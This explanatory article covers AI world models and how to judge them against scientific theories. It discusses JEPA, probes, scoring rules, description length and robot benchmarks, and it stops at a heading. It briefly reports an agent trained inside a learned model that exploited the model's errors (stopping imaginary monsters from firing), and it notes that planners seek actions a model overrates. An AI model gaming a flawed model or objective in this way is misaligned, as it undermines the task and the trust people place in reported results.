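# Can AI build better models of reality than science has, and how would we tell?

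## What an internal model of reality is, and the claim that AI will build better ones

In artificial intelligence, a world model is what a system has learned about how its surroundings are structured and how they change. The system uses it to predict what will happen next or what an action would do. People rely on something similar. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street brakes because a child may follow. Researchers have tried to give machines this ability since the 1960s, and the success of large neural networks has raised the possibility that AI systems could develop larger and more accurate models of reality than human science has.

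### From Craik to neural networks

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, try out alternatives on it and act on the best one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how AI researchers used this idea. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, using a model that its programmer had written by hand. Handwritten models did not work in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. He said the world "is its own best model," since a robot can simply look again.

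Researchers could avoid writing a model by hand if the system learned one itself. In 1990 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward by trial and error), described an architecture called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a model from its own experience and plans with it while continuing to act (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*).

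David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning with their 2018 paper "World Models". Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, credits the paper as the first systematic treatment there. In their system, one network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action, and a small controller chose the actions. For a shooting game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they called a dream, and it then worked in the real game. In some dreams, though, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired, which failed in the real game. The learned model was good enough to train in, and its errors came to light only because training the controller amounted to a search for them.

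### Two things that share a name

ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "world model" has become a buzzword. He uses the term for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its actions, which is a representation inside a system. Companies also apply it to products that generate scenes for a user to explore. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* makes the same distinction between reconstructions of a scene and an internal model of how reality works.

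Genie 4 is the current example of such a product. Google DeepMind announced it as a research preview on October 27, 2026. A user describes a landscape and moves through it, and can change the weather or add a character as it runs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 4's predecessor. Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* lists the limits: objects and visual details can drift as a simulation runs longer, real places are rendered imperfectly, and a session lasts a few minutes.

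A system that generates such scenes must have learned a lot about how the world looks and moves. How much of the physics it has right is harder to judge from the pictures. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who founded the start-up World Labs, gives the example of a picture of a planned hospital wing that looks splendid but doesn't show whether the building would stand up. The comparison with science therefore depends on the system's internal model, and generated video is one kind of evidence about that model.

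### How learning to predict could produce a model

The central concept is the state of a system, which is the set of facts about it at one moment that suffice to determine what comes next, or to give the probabilities. If we ignore the air, the state of a ball in flight is its position and velocity, and its colour is irrelevant. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) stresses that no agent sees the state directly. An agent receives observations, such as the pixels of a video frame, and has to infer the state from them. In the standard notation, the world moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) when the agent takes action a, and the agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′). A world model is a learned, usually partial, approximation of these two functions.

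Most current systems learn the stand-in by prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes a sequence and predicts each item from the items before it. The items can be fragments of words, patches of video or measured positions. During training, software repeatedly compares the predictions with what came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. A foundation model is a large network trained this way on broad data, which developers can then adapt to many tasks.

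Training can push a network to find states and laws it was never given, because using them lowers its prediction error. Suppose the sequence records the height of a thrown ball ten times a second. A network that predicts each height by repeating the last one will be wrong almost every time. It will do better if it adds the difference between the last two heights, which is a measure of velocity, a quantity the data doesn't list. It will do better still if it also allows for the steady change in that difference, which is the effect of gravity.

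The same pressure also favours any shortcut that happens to work on the training data. A network trained only on balls thrown on Earth can treat the strength of Earth's gravity as a fixed number, and its predictions would then be wrong on the Moon.

To predict further ahead, a model has to feed its own outputs back in as inputs, which is called a rollout. Any errors in those outputs go back in too. If each step increases the existing error by 10%, fifty steps multiply it by about 117. So a model that predicts one step very accurately can still be useless over the period we care about.

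### What a scientific model is

A scientific model is a publicly stated theory or simulation that people can inspect and apply to new questions. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The equation contains the whole law, so anyone can see which quantities matter according to it and which, like colour or temperature, do not.

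Newton's formula also transfers to new problems without refitting. It applies to falling fruit, tides and moons, and in 1846 astronomers used it to find a planet nobody had identified. Uranus was straying from its calculated path, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen body would have to be to cause this, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

People have also spent centuries trying to find where Newton's law of gravity fails. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. Such a small discrepancy counted against Newton's law because the law gave an exact prediction.

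A trained network starts at a disadvantage on the first of these points. Even if its developers publish all of its billions of internal numbers, a reader still can't see what it assumes. But much of working science also falls short of Newton's standard, so it would be unfair to hold AI to it everywhere. Numerical weather models, for example, use adjustable approximations for processes such as cloud formation that are too small for the models to resolve.

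### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that AI will build better models of reality than science can mean that its models will cover more of the world, predict it more accurately, or capture more of the mechanisms behind it. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Tide tables fitted to long records from one harbour can be very accurate there but are no use on another coast. The laws governing a double pendulum are known exactly, yet nobody can forecast its swings for long, because even a tiny error in the starting position grows quickly.

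The claim that AI will build better models of reality is easiest to believe when "better" means broader coverage. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, puts the training text of a typical language model at some 20 trillion words, which would take a person reading nine hours a day 400,000 years to read. No scientist knows the literature that broadly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger claim. According to Mint, he said in 2023 that training a language model amounts to "learning a world model". The reasoning is that a system can compress the internet into a few hundred gigabytes only by learning the principles behind the text. This is a serious argument, but those principles include how people write and what they believe, including their mistakes, and text contains little about anything nobody has measured.

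The argument that AI models will be more accurate relies on systems too complicated for anyone to describe in full. LeCun gives the example of a modern turbofan engine with more than a thousand sensors, and says layered world models can learn causal, predictive models of it directly from the data. His reasoning is sound within limits, because engineers simplify their equations to make them usable, and a learned model can pick up regularities that the simplifications leave out. Weather and protein structure offer the most thorough tests of this argument.

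The boldest version of the claim is about mechanism. LeCun's closing slide asks whether his approach could yield "universal causal models of any complex system", including human cells and organs. Writers on superintelligence have been less tentative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Science is one such domain, so a superintelligence would by definition have better models in all three senses, but the definition does not show that anyone can build one.

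Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave an argument for this claim in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He argued that humans extract only a small part of the information in what they see, and that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But many other hypotheses, including Newton's law, also fit three frames, and only more data can distinguish them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that stage. His reasoner can also consider every hypothesis at once, which no trained network can do. The argument still supports the weaker claim that human scientists may be far from the limit of what existing data could teach them.

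### The dispute over method

LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), argues that a world model should not try to predict every detail. If a ball may bounce left or right, a network trained to minimise its average pixel error will predict a blur between the two. Newer video generators avoid this by picking one possible future, so blurring is now a much weaker objection to predicting pixels. But predicting them still wastes effort, because most of what a camera records, such as the flicker of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant.

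LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns each observation into an abstract summary, and another predicts the next summary from the current one and the action taken. The networks could make perfect predictions by giving every observation the same summary, so training adds a penalty that keeps the summaries different from one another. Planning with summaries can be much faster than planning with generated pixels. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, reports that a JEPA model for robots needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes using generated pixels.

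*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) stacks several such models, each predicting further ahead than the one below and setting goals for it. Three levels raised the success rate of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze from 18% to 73%. The upper levels kept the robot's location but lost the pose of its legs, which is the kind of detail LeCun wants models to discard. The three-level version did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the short recordings provided too little training data.

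A theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero gives conditions under which an abstract summary must match something real. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), one form of JEPA recovers the true underlying variables, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a bell-curve distribution and the data cover the possible states evenly. The three tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm. The match to the true joint angles reached about 0.95 (1 is perfect) when the data covered the states evenly, but never passed 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. Astronomers and doctors rarely get such even coverage. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds the practical objection that trying to rebuild the original observation from the summary is a good way to find out what the summary has lost. This matters in science because a discarded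 detail may turn out to be the discovery.

Li proposes to model space itself. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. World Labs sorts world models into renderers that output pictures, simulators that output states and planners that output actions. Li considers simulators the most important, because a system with the right geometry and physics can derive both the pictures and the actions from them. The company's Marble software builds a whole three-dimensional space at the start, whereas a video generator generates the next room only when the user walks in. She concedes that suitable 3D data are scarce and that generated shapes can look correct while passing through themselves. Her test for a simulator is whether it obeys Newton's laws, so on her account AI has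 to match existing physics, not improve on it.

Sutton and Gary Marcus both deny that language models are world models, for nearly opposite reasons. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said a learner needs to act, see the result and correct itself. Developers now do train language models by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but this addresses only part of his objection and does little to address it for the physical world. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants explicit structures that a program can consult and update, such as a chess program's record of where every piece is. Sutton has long distrusted such structures. Marcus pointed out in 2025 that language models still made illegal chess moves even though their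 training data had included the rules many times over.

Those who expect language models to be enough reply that the structure is there but hard to see. Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "the LLM already has a very good world model", but added that researchers do not really understand how it works. Their favourite evidence is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Mint reports that researchers found the state of the board represented inside the network and could change the network's model of the game by altering that representation.

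Quanta Magazine describes the sceptical view that such networks hold "bags of heuristics", scores of separate rules of thumb that may not agree with one another. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, though a consistent street map would have made the detours easy. The result shows that a model can predict almost perfectly with an incoherent internal map. But this model was trained only on routes and is very different from today's largest systems, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in larger models.

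## How a learned model can be scored against a scientific theory

A high test score doesn't establish that a model is right, as the Manhattan example showed. Researchers can compare a learned model with a scientific theory by scoring its predictions, trying it in unfamiliar conditions, deliberately changing something and seeing whether it predicts the effect, measuring how compactly it describes the data, looking inside the network, or checking whether it leads to better decisions. A bad model can do well on any one of these measures, usually for a different reason on each.

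### Scoring predictions

A forecaster who is unsure should state probabilities. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on those probabilities and the actual outcome, and it must not reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If the penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), her expected penalty is 0.42 if she says 70% and only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by overstating her confidence. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the distance. Her expected penalty is then 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, and it is lowest when she states the probability she actually believes.

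*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general definition of a proper scoring rule. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for the forecast P when the outcome is y, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The scoring rule S is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. A network trained to minimise an improper penalty can learn to give false probabilities.

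The logarithmic score is a strictly proper rule with a penalty of −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 2 bits if it was one quarter. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, p(y) is a probability density.

For example, suppose two forecasters each predict tomorrow's temperature with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around a best guess. One forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the other's have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and both state theirs correctly. Each forecaster's average score is log₂(σ√(2πe)), where σ is the standard deviation. This comes to 2.05 bits for the better forecaster and 3.05 for the other, a difference of exactly 1 bit per observation. After a hundred days the difference will be about 100 bits, which means that the better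 forecaster gave the actual record a probability about 2¹⁰⁰ times higher.

The score also penalizes false confidence. If the forecaster whose errors have a spread of 2 degrees claims a spread of only 1, her average penalty rises from 3.05 bits to 4.21. Even a perfect forecaster is penalized, because some of the variation is unpredictable. When a forecast matches the true distribution, its average penalty is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory (Du, 2020, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*).

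Meteorologists more often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. According to *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022), it is popular partly because it has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the size of the error.

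These two rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. Du gives an example in which the outcomes follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. One forecaster overstates the spread and the other understates it by the same factor. If that factor is two, the wide forecast does better on the logarithmic score (2.51 bits against 3.21, where lower is better), and the narrow one does better on the CRPS (0.61 against 0.66, where lower is also better). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even infinite data would not resolve such a disagreement. A perfect forecaster wins under every proper rule, but real forecasters are imperfect, so researchers have to pick the rule that suits their question.

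Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, because a forecast can get a good CRPS even if it gave the actual outcome no chance, provided the outcome fell near the middle of the distribution. But the logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes it as local, since it depends only on the probability at the actual outcome, whereas the CRPS takes account of how far the rest of the forecast was from that outcome. The CRPS is therefore probably more useful for a flood forecast that is wrong by only ten centimetres.

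Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information beyond the average. A good forecast must also be sharp, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness together, so a forecaster needs both to score well.

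Many scientific theories predict a single number without probabilities. To score one of them this way, researchers have to add an estimate of its likely error, which they can base on its past performance. They should do the same for a network that outputs a single number. Many machine-learning papers instead report the root mean squared error, which does not account for stated uncertainty, and Du blames its continued use for confusion and badly tuned forecasting systems.

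### A pendulum outside its usual range

A model can score very well under any of these rules if the test cases resemble its training data. A pendulum shows why this is a problem. Its period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is usually given as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. The formula does not include the amplitude, which is how far the pendulum swings to each side, so it gives a one-metre pendulum a period of 2.01 seconds whether the swing is small or large.

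The formula comes from an approximation called the small-angle theory. Gravity pulls the pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, and the small-angle theory replaces sin θ with θ. The two are nearly equal for small angles. At 60 degrees, though, the true force is 17% weaker than the small-angle theory assumes, so a pendulum that swings this far takes longer to return. If T₀ is the small-angle period and θ₀ is the amplitude in radians, the exact period is

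T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

It is longer than the small-angle period by 0.4% at an amplitude of 15 degrees and by 7.3% at 60 degrees.

Suppose an experimenter can time the period to within 0.5%, or about 10 milliseconds. On swings of up to 15 degrees, the two theories never differ by more than this, so the data can barely separate them. On a swing of 60 degrees, they differ by almost fifteen times the timing error. By the logarithmic score, twenty swings spaced evenly up to 15 degrees favour the exact theory by about 2.4 bits in total, or about 1 bit if the experimenter has to estimate gravity from the same swings. The single large swing favours it by about 155 bits. Thousands of small swings could also distinguish the theories if the timing errors were purely random, but repetition would not remove a systematic error, such as a stopwatch that runs slow.

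A network trained only on small pendulum swings may have learned the exact law, the approximate one or something else. Its score on more small swings won't show which, but an out-of-distribution test, which uses conditions unlike those in the training data, can.

Such a test shows only how accurate a model is under the particular change the tester made. A third "model" could be just a table of stored periods that returns the entry for the nearest amplitude. For a 60-degree swing, it gives 2.01 seconds, the same wrong answer as the small-angle theory. But if we lengthen the pendulum to four metres, the small-angle theory correctly predicts that the period of a small swing doubles, while the table still gives 2.01 seconds.

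It can also be hard to tell whether a condition is new to a model. Nobody can check everything in a foundation model's training data, and a language model that gives the correct period for a pendulum at 60 degrees may be repeating a textbook. Failure can mislead too, because a network trained only on data from Earth will get the Moon wrong, but Newton would also have needed to know the strength of the Moon's gravity.

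### Why watching is sometimes not enough

More observations do not always help, because different physical systems can look identical until somebody acts on them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. For example, if we ignore the air, a one-kilogram weight and a five-kilogram weight on strings of equal length swing identically, because a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass. No amount of video will show which is which. But if we give each weight the same brief push, the lighter one moves off five times as fast.

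Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, use this problem to argue that training on observations alone cannot give a robot the model it needs. In one of their simulations, a ball rolls down a ramp into a cup of liquid. Steel, wooden and aluminium balls can look nearly the same, but they hit the cup with different momentum, so one may tip it over while another does not. They get around the problem by having a simulated robot make a test pour before it pours half a glass of an unknown liquid. Software then searches for the viscosity that best explains when the liquid first reached the receiving glass, how fast the glass filled, how much spilled and how much stayed behind. The robot uses that estimate to plan the real pour.

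Thorpe and colleagues also showed pictures of ramp scenes to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and asked what would happen. It usually identified the relevant effects, such as momentum and sloshing, but often predicted only that the cup might tip. They count this as a failure, but it is at least partly right, because by their own argument a picture may not be enough to determine whether the cup tips. A better test would have asked for a probability and scored it. They used four scenes and five repetitions of each question, so the results illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

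The remedy is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system and checking whether the model predicts the consequences correctly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between observing and intervening in computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. A model trained by watching learns P(future | history), the probability of what comes next given what has happened so far. A robot or an experimenter needs P(future | history, do(action)), the probability of what comes next given that history if someone sets the action from outside.

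The two can differ even when the recordings include the actions. Suppose an operator teaches a robot to carry cups and moves slowly whenever a cup is very full, which she can feel but the camera can't record. Slow movements then go with spills in the recordings. A model that learns this pattern predicts well while the operator is in charge, but a robot that relies on it will hurry with a full cup to avoid a spill. According to Yu and colleagues, recordings are enough if nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and if the recordings include the kinds of action we want to ask about. Recordings from a fully instrumented simulator can meet both conditions, but video of people at work generally can't, because software has to guess the actions from the pictures.

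Interventions are the most direct test of whether a model has the mechanism right, but the test is too easy if it uses only actions that were common in training. In some parts of science, interventions are also impossible. Astronomers cannot push a planet, so they have to wait for an unusual case or look for one in old records. The discovery of Neptune was a test of this kind.

### Description length

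The table of periods raises the separate question of how to penalise a model that has merely memorised its data. One answer is to use description length, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to record the data given that model. In 1978 the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model with the smallest total. Once we fix how finely to round the data, the number of bits needed to record each observation is the model's penalty for that observation under the logarithmic score. The bits needed to state the model add a penalty for complexity, which the logarithmic score does not include.

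We can work this out for the twenty small swings. Suppose the experimenter records each period to the nearest 2 milliseconds. Each entry in the table then takes about 11 bits, enough to specify any value up to four seconds, and there are no errors left to record. With a correct theory, we only need to record the timing error, which takes about 4.4 bits per swing. Suppose also that the small-angle formula takes 60 bits to write down and the exact one takes 80. These sizes are illustrative, because they depend on the notation.

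| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to record the 20 swings | Total | Total after one added swing of 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of periods | 220 | 0 | 220 | 231 |
| Small-angle theory | 60 | 90 | 150 | 310 |
| Exact theory | 80 | 87 | 167 | 172 |

The table makes no prediction errors, but it gives the longest description of the small swings, so memorisation scores badly on this measure. The small-angle theory scores best on those swings, because the exact theory's formula is 20 bits longer and doesn't reduce the errors enough to make up for it. Choosing the small-angle theory is therefore reasonable on this evidence, although it is the wrong choice. Once the data include a single large swing, the exact theory scores far better than the small-angle theory, which then scores worse than even the table.

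The only way to defend the small-angle theory is to list the large swing as an exception. This adds about 15 bits and brings the total to 165, less than the exact theory's 172. Scientists do something similar when they set aside a single odd result as a mistake. After a second large swing, the exact theory has the lower total, because it needs 176 bits while the small-angle theory with its list of exceptions needs 181.

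The measure is harder to apply to neural networks. A network with a billion internal numbers of 16 bits each takes two gigabytes to write down, and no record of a pendulum would be long enough for the network to save that much space in describing it. One solution is to score the network while it learns. It predicts each new batch of data before training on it, and the sum of its penalties counts as the description length. Anyone with the training program could rebuild the network step by step, so the description doesn't need to include the billion numbers. Networks that learn a regularity from few examples score better under this method. The score still depends on what the designers built into the program, just as the length of a formula depends on the notation.

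### Looking inside with probes

Researchers study what a network has learned by using probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether a network that predicts pendulum swings represents the pendulum's velocity. We run the network on many swings whose velocities we know, record its internal activity, and fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that turns the activity into a velocity. If the formula also works on swings we didn't use to fit it, the network represents velocity in a form that is easy to read.

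A probe can compute a quantity that the network never did. For example, a flexible probe given the last two positions can subtract them to get the velocity. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A network may also contain a quantity without using it. Researchers can test for this, as they did with the network trained on Othello moves, by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the predictions change to match.

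Even a successful probe is only weak evidence that the network combines the quantities correctly. Yu and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which models did well on standard probes but had no coherent representation of how one state leads to the next. Vafa's alternative is to test whether a model treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't. For example, a model should make the same forecast for a pendulum weight that was dropped and one that was thrown, once both pass the same point at the same speed and in the same direction.

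Underdetermination also limits probes. Suppose we probe whether a network represents the force on the pendulum as proportional to θ or to sin θ. On swings of up to 15 degrees, the two differ by at most 1.1%, and few probes are that precise. Researchers have used a related method, the inductive bias probe, on planetary orbits. They give the network a little new data and observe how it extrapolates.

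### The dispute over usefulness

Several groups argued in 2026 that a world model is best judged by the quality of the decisions it leads to. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model's value this way. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives a practical reason. Robot trials and scientific experiments are slow and expensive, so an agent should do most of its practice inside a learned model, and the model is good if what the agent learns there also works in the real world.

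Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, write that researchers have standard measures of how realistic a video looks, but no generally accepted measure of whether its physics is correct that works for every task. They also say that realism scores are only weakly related to how well a model supports planning.

Yu and colleagues make the most careful case. They limit their claim to models that developers present as aids to decision-making, and accept that picture quality is a proper test for models that only have to make videos. Their argument relies on objective mismatch, an older finding from reinforcement learning that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step is often a poor guide to how well an agent can act on its predictions. For example, a model of a kitchen may predict the wallpaper perfectly but slightly misplace the edge of the table. The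 model would score well on accuracy averaged over all the pixels, but a robot that relied on it to put plates on the table could drop them.

Planning makes this worse because a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. The game-playing controller that learned to stop imaginary monsters from firing had found such actions. Yu and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how much a model overestimates the results of plans optimised with it. Among roughly forty studies that used world models for robots and similar tasks, they found essentially none that reported this measurement.

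Testing decisions in the real world is expensive, so it would help to know which automatic measures can substitute for it. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the robotics company GigaAI, provides the largest body of evidence. In its benchmark, a robot's control program, or policy, chooses an action, and a world model generates video of the result. The policy then reacts to that video, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The study used 324,000 generated segments from a public competition with more than 100 teams, joined into episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Human graders compared each episode with what had happened on a real robot and scored it from 0 to 3.

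Ma and colleagues then calculated each automatic measure's correlation with the human scores across the competition entries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Perspective and depth look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| A written description of the video matches one of the real recording | 0.11 |
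| An AI judge finds contact, force and friction realistic | −0.11 |
| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The results at the bottom are negative because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is worthless for judging a robot. The benchmark's stability measures already included a penalty for lack of motion, but it was evidently too small. The AI judge's result is more worrying for anyone who wants to measure physics automatically, because it tested physics most directly and its result was still slightly negative.

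The high correlations at the top don't necessarily contradict Chen and Zhu's statement that realism is a weak guide to usefulness, because the human score was partly a score for realism. A correct outcome (the robot succeeds in the video if it succeeded in reality, and fails if it failed) was worth two points, and good picture quality was worth one, so measures of picture quality were bound to do fairly well. The correlations also show only which measures rank world models in the same order as the graders. They don't show whether a world model ranks robot policies in the same order as real trials, which Ma and colleagues name as their main target. The study is good evidence that some popular measures are misleading, but weaker evidence that the others can be trusted.

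Usefulness is a weak test of truth because a model can be useful for one task and wrong in general. The pendulum in a clock always swings through about the same small angle, and a clockmaker only needs a model to give her the pendulum's period. The small-angle theory, the exact theory and the table of remembered periods are therefore equally useful to her. Similarly, navigators who steer by the stars still calculate as though the sky turned around the Earth, and they reach their destinations.

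Some work on the other side supports this objection. Thorpe and colleagues want a robot to build a new model for each question, as simple as that question allows, and they concede that no single simplified model will work for every intervention. This may be a sensible way to build robots, but it gives up on the general model that we want to compare with science.

The best reply is to test the model on a wider range of decisions. Yu and colleagues draw on a result called value equivalence, which treats two models as interchangeable if they lead to the same evaluations for a given set of policies and goals. As the set grows, fewer wrong models can pass. If the clockmaker must also design pendulums of other lengths, the table fails, and the small-angle theory fails too once the work includes playground swings that move through large angles. Yang makes the related point that all tasks take place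 in one world with one set of physical laws, so a model that serves all of them would have to respect those laws. This is not a proof, because any real test covers a limited set of tasks that somebody chose. Usefulness is convincing evidence of a model's general accuracy only when the tasks are varied and its developers did not know them in advance.

### What makes a comparison fair

Even a good measure gives a misleading result unless the learned model and the scientific one are tested on the same question. Suppose the question is when a pendulum will next pass its lowest point. It would be unfair to train a network on exactly that and compare it with a physicist's general simulation of pendulums in moving air. It would also be unfair to praise the simulation for answering questions on which the network wasn't tested. Researchers should also choose the scoring rule before they see the results,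 because a different proper rule might reverse the ranking.

Both also need the same inputs. A physicist who knows the length of the pendulum has a large advantage over a network that has to estimate it from a blurred video. The network can have the advantage when it receives measurements that the scientific model was never designed to use. This can fairly count as a strength in using data, but it doesn't show which of them has the better law.

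The two forecasts should also be scored at the same resolution. Average rainfall over a county is easier to predict than rainfall in each village, and when forecasts are scored by average squared error, a blurred one can beat a detailed one that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. Researchers can average both forecasts over the same areas and periods before scoring them.

Errors in the starting conditions should be treated separately from errors in the law. Du lists uncertainty about the initial state, limited computing power and faults in the model itself as separate reasons forecasts fail. If an experimenter releases a pendulum from 60 degrees but writes down 58, the exact theory will get the period wrong by about half a percent because of the experimenter's mistake. In a simulation, researchers can give both models the true starting state. With real data, they can run each model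 many times from slightly different starting points, all consistent with the measurements, and see whether the actual outcome falls within the spread. If it repeatedly falls outside, the law is probably wrong.

The test data must stay out of the training data. Ma and colleagues removed near-duplicate recordings from their benchmark and kept each episode entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that no model was tested on an episode it had partly trained on. Even a file name can leak the answer. Thorpe and colleagues hid the names of their image files from GPT-5.5, since a name such as "cup_water.png" would have revealed what was in the cup. For a model trained on much of the internet, the safest test uses events that happened after its training ended. The same rule applies to the scientific model, because people fit its constants to past data.

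## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts with and without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a good case for comparing learned and scientific models, because we know both a rule that forecasts them and the law that explains the rule. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers can use his rules to compute where a planet will be, but the rules don't apply to cannonballs or tides. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, published in 1687, explain the ellipses and also apply to cannonballs and tides. A network that forecasts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's rules, something like Newton's law, or neither. Researchers developed ways to distinguish these possibilities on board games and street maps before testing them on planets.

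### Earlier tests on board games and street maps

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. The Othello network mentioned earlier is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023. It learned to pick legal moves almost every time, and when the researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board.

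Their probes had to be small neural networks, but Neel Nanda and colleagues showed later that year that a weighted sum was enough if the probe was trained to detect "the current player's disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat this as a weakness of probes, since the result depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the board. In 2024 another group analyzed the internals of Othello-GPT and concluded that it computed the state of the board with a "bag of heuristics", rules that each covered a particular pattern of moves.

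These findings are compatible. A large enough collection of rules can produce a mostly correct board that a probe can read, but the network's own moves may not depend on that board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested this on 15,000 unseen games by comparing three sets of moves: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board a probe read, and those to which the network gave a reasonable probability. The legal moves on the two boards matched each other significantly better than the network's moves matched either set, so a probe can recover the board more faithfully than the network uses it.

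In the 2024 Manhattan study described earlier, Keyon Vafa's team made this sort of incoherence visible by drawing the street map that the network's taxi routes implied. The map included streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

### How the inductive bias probe works

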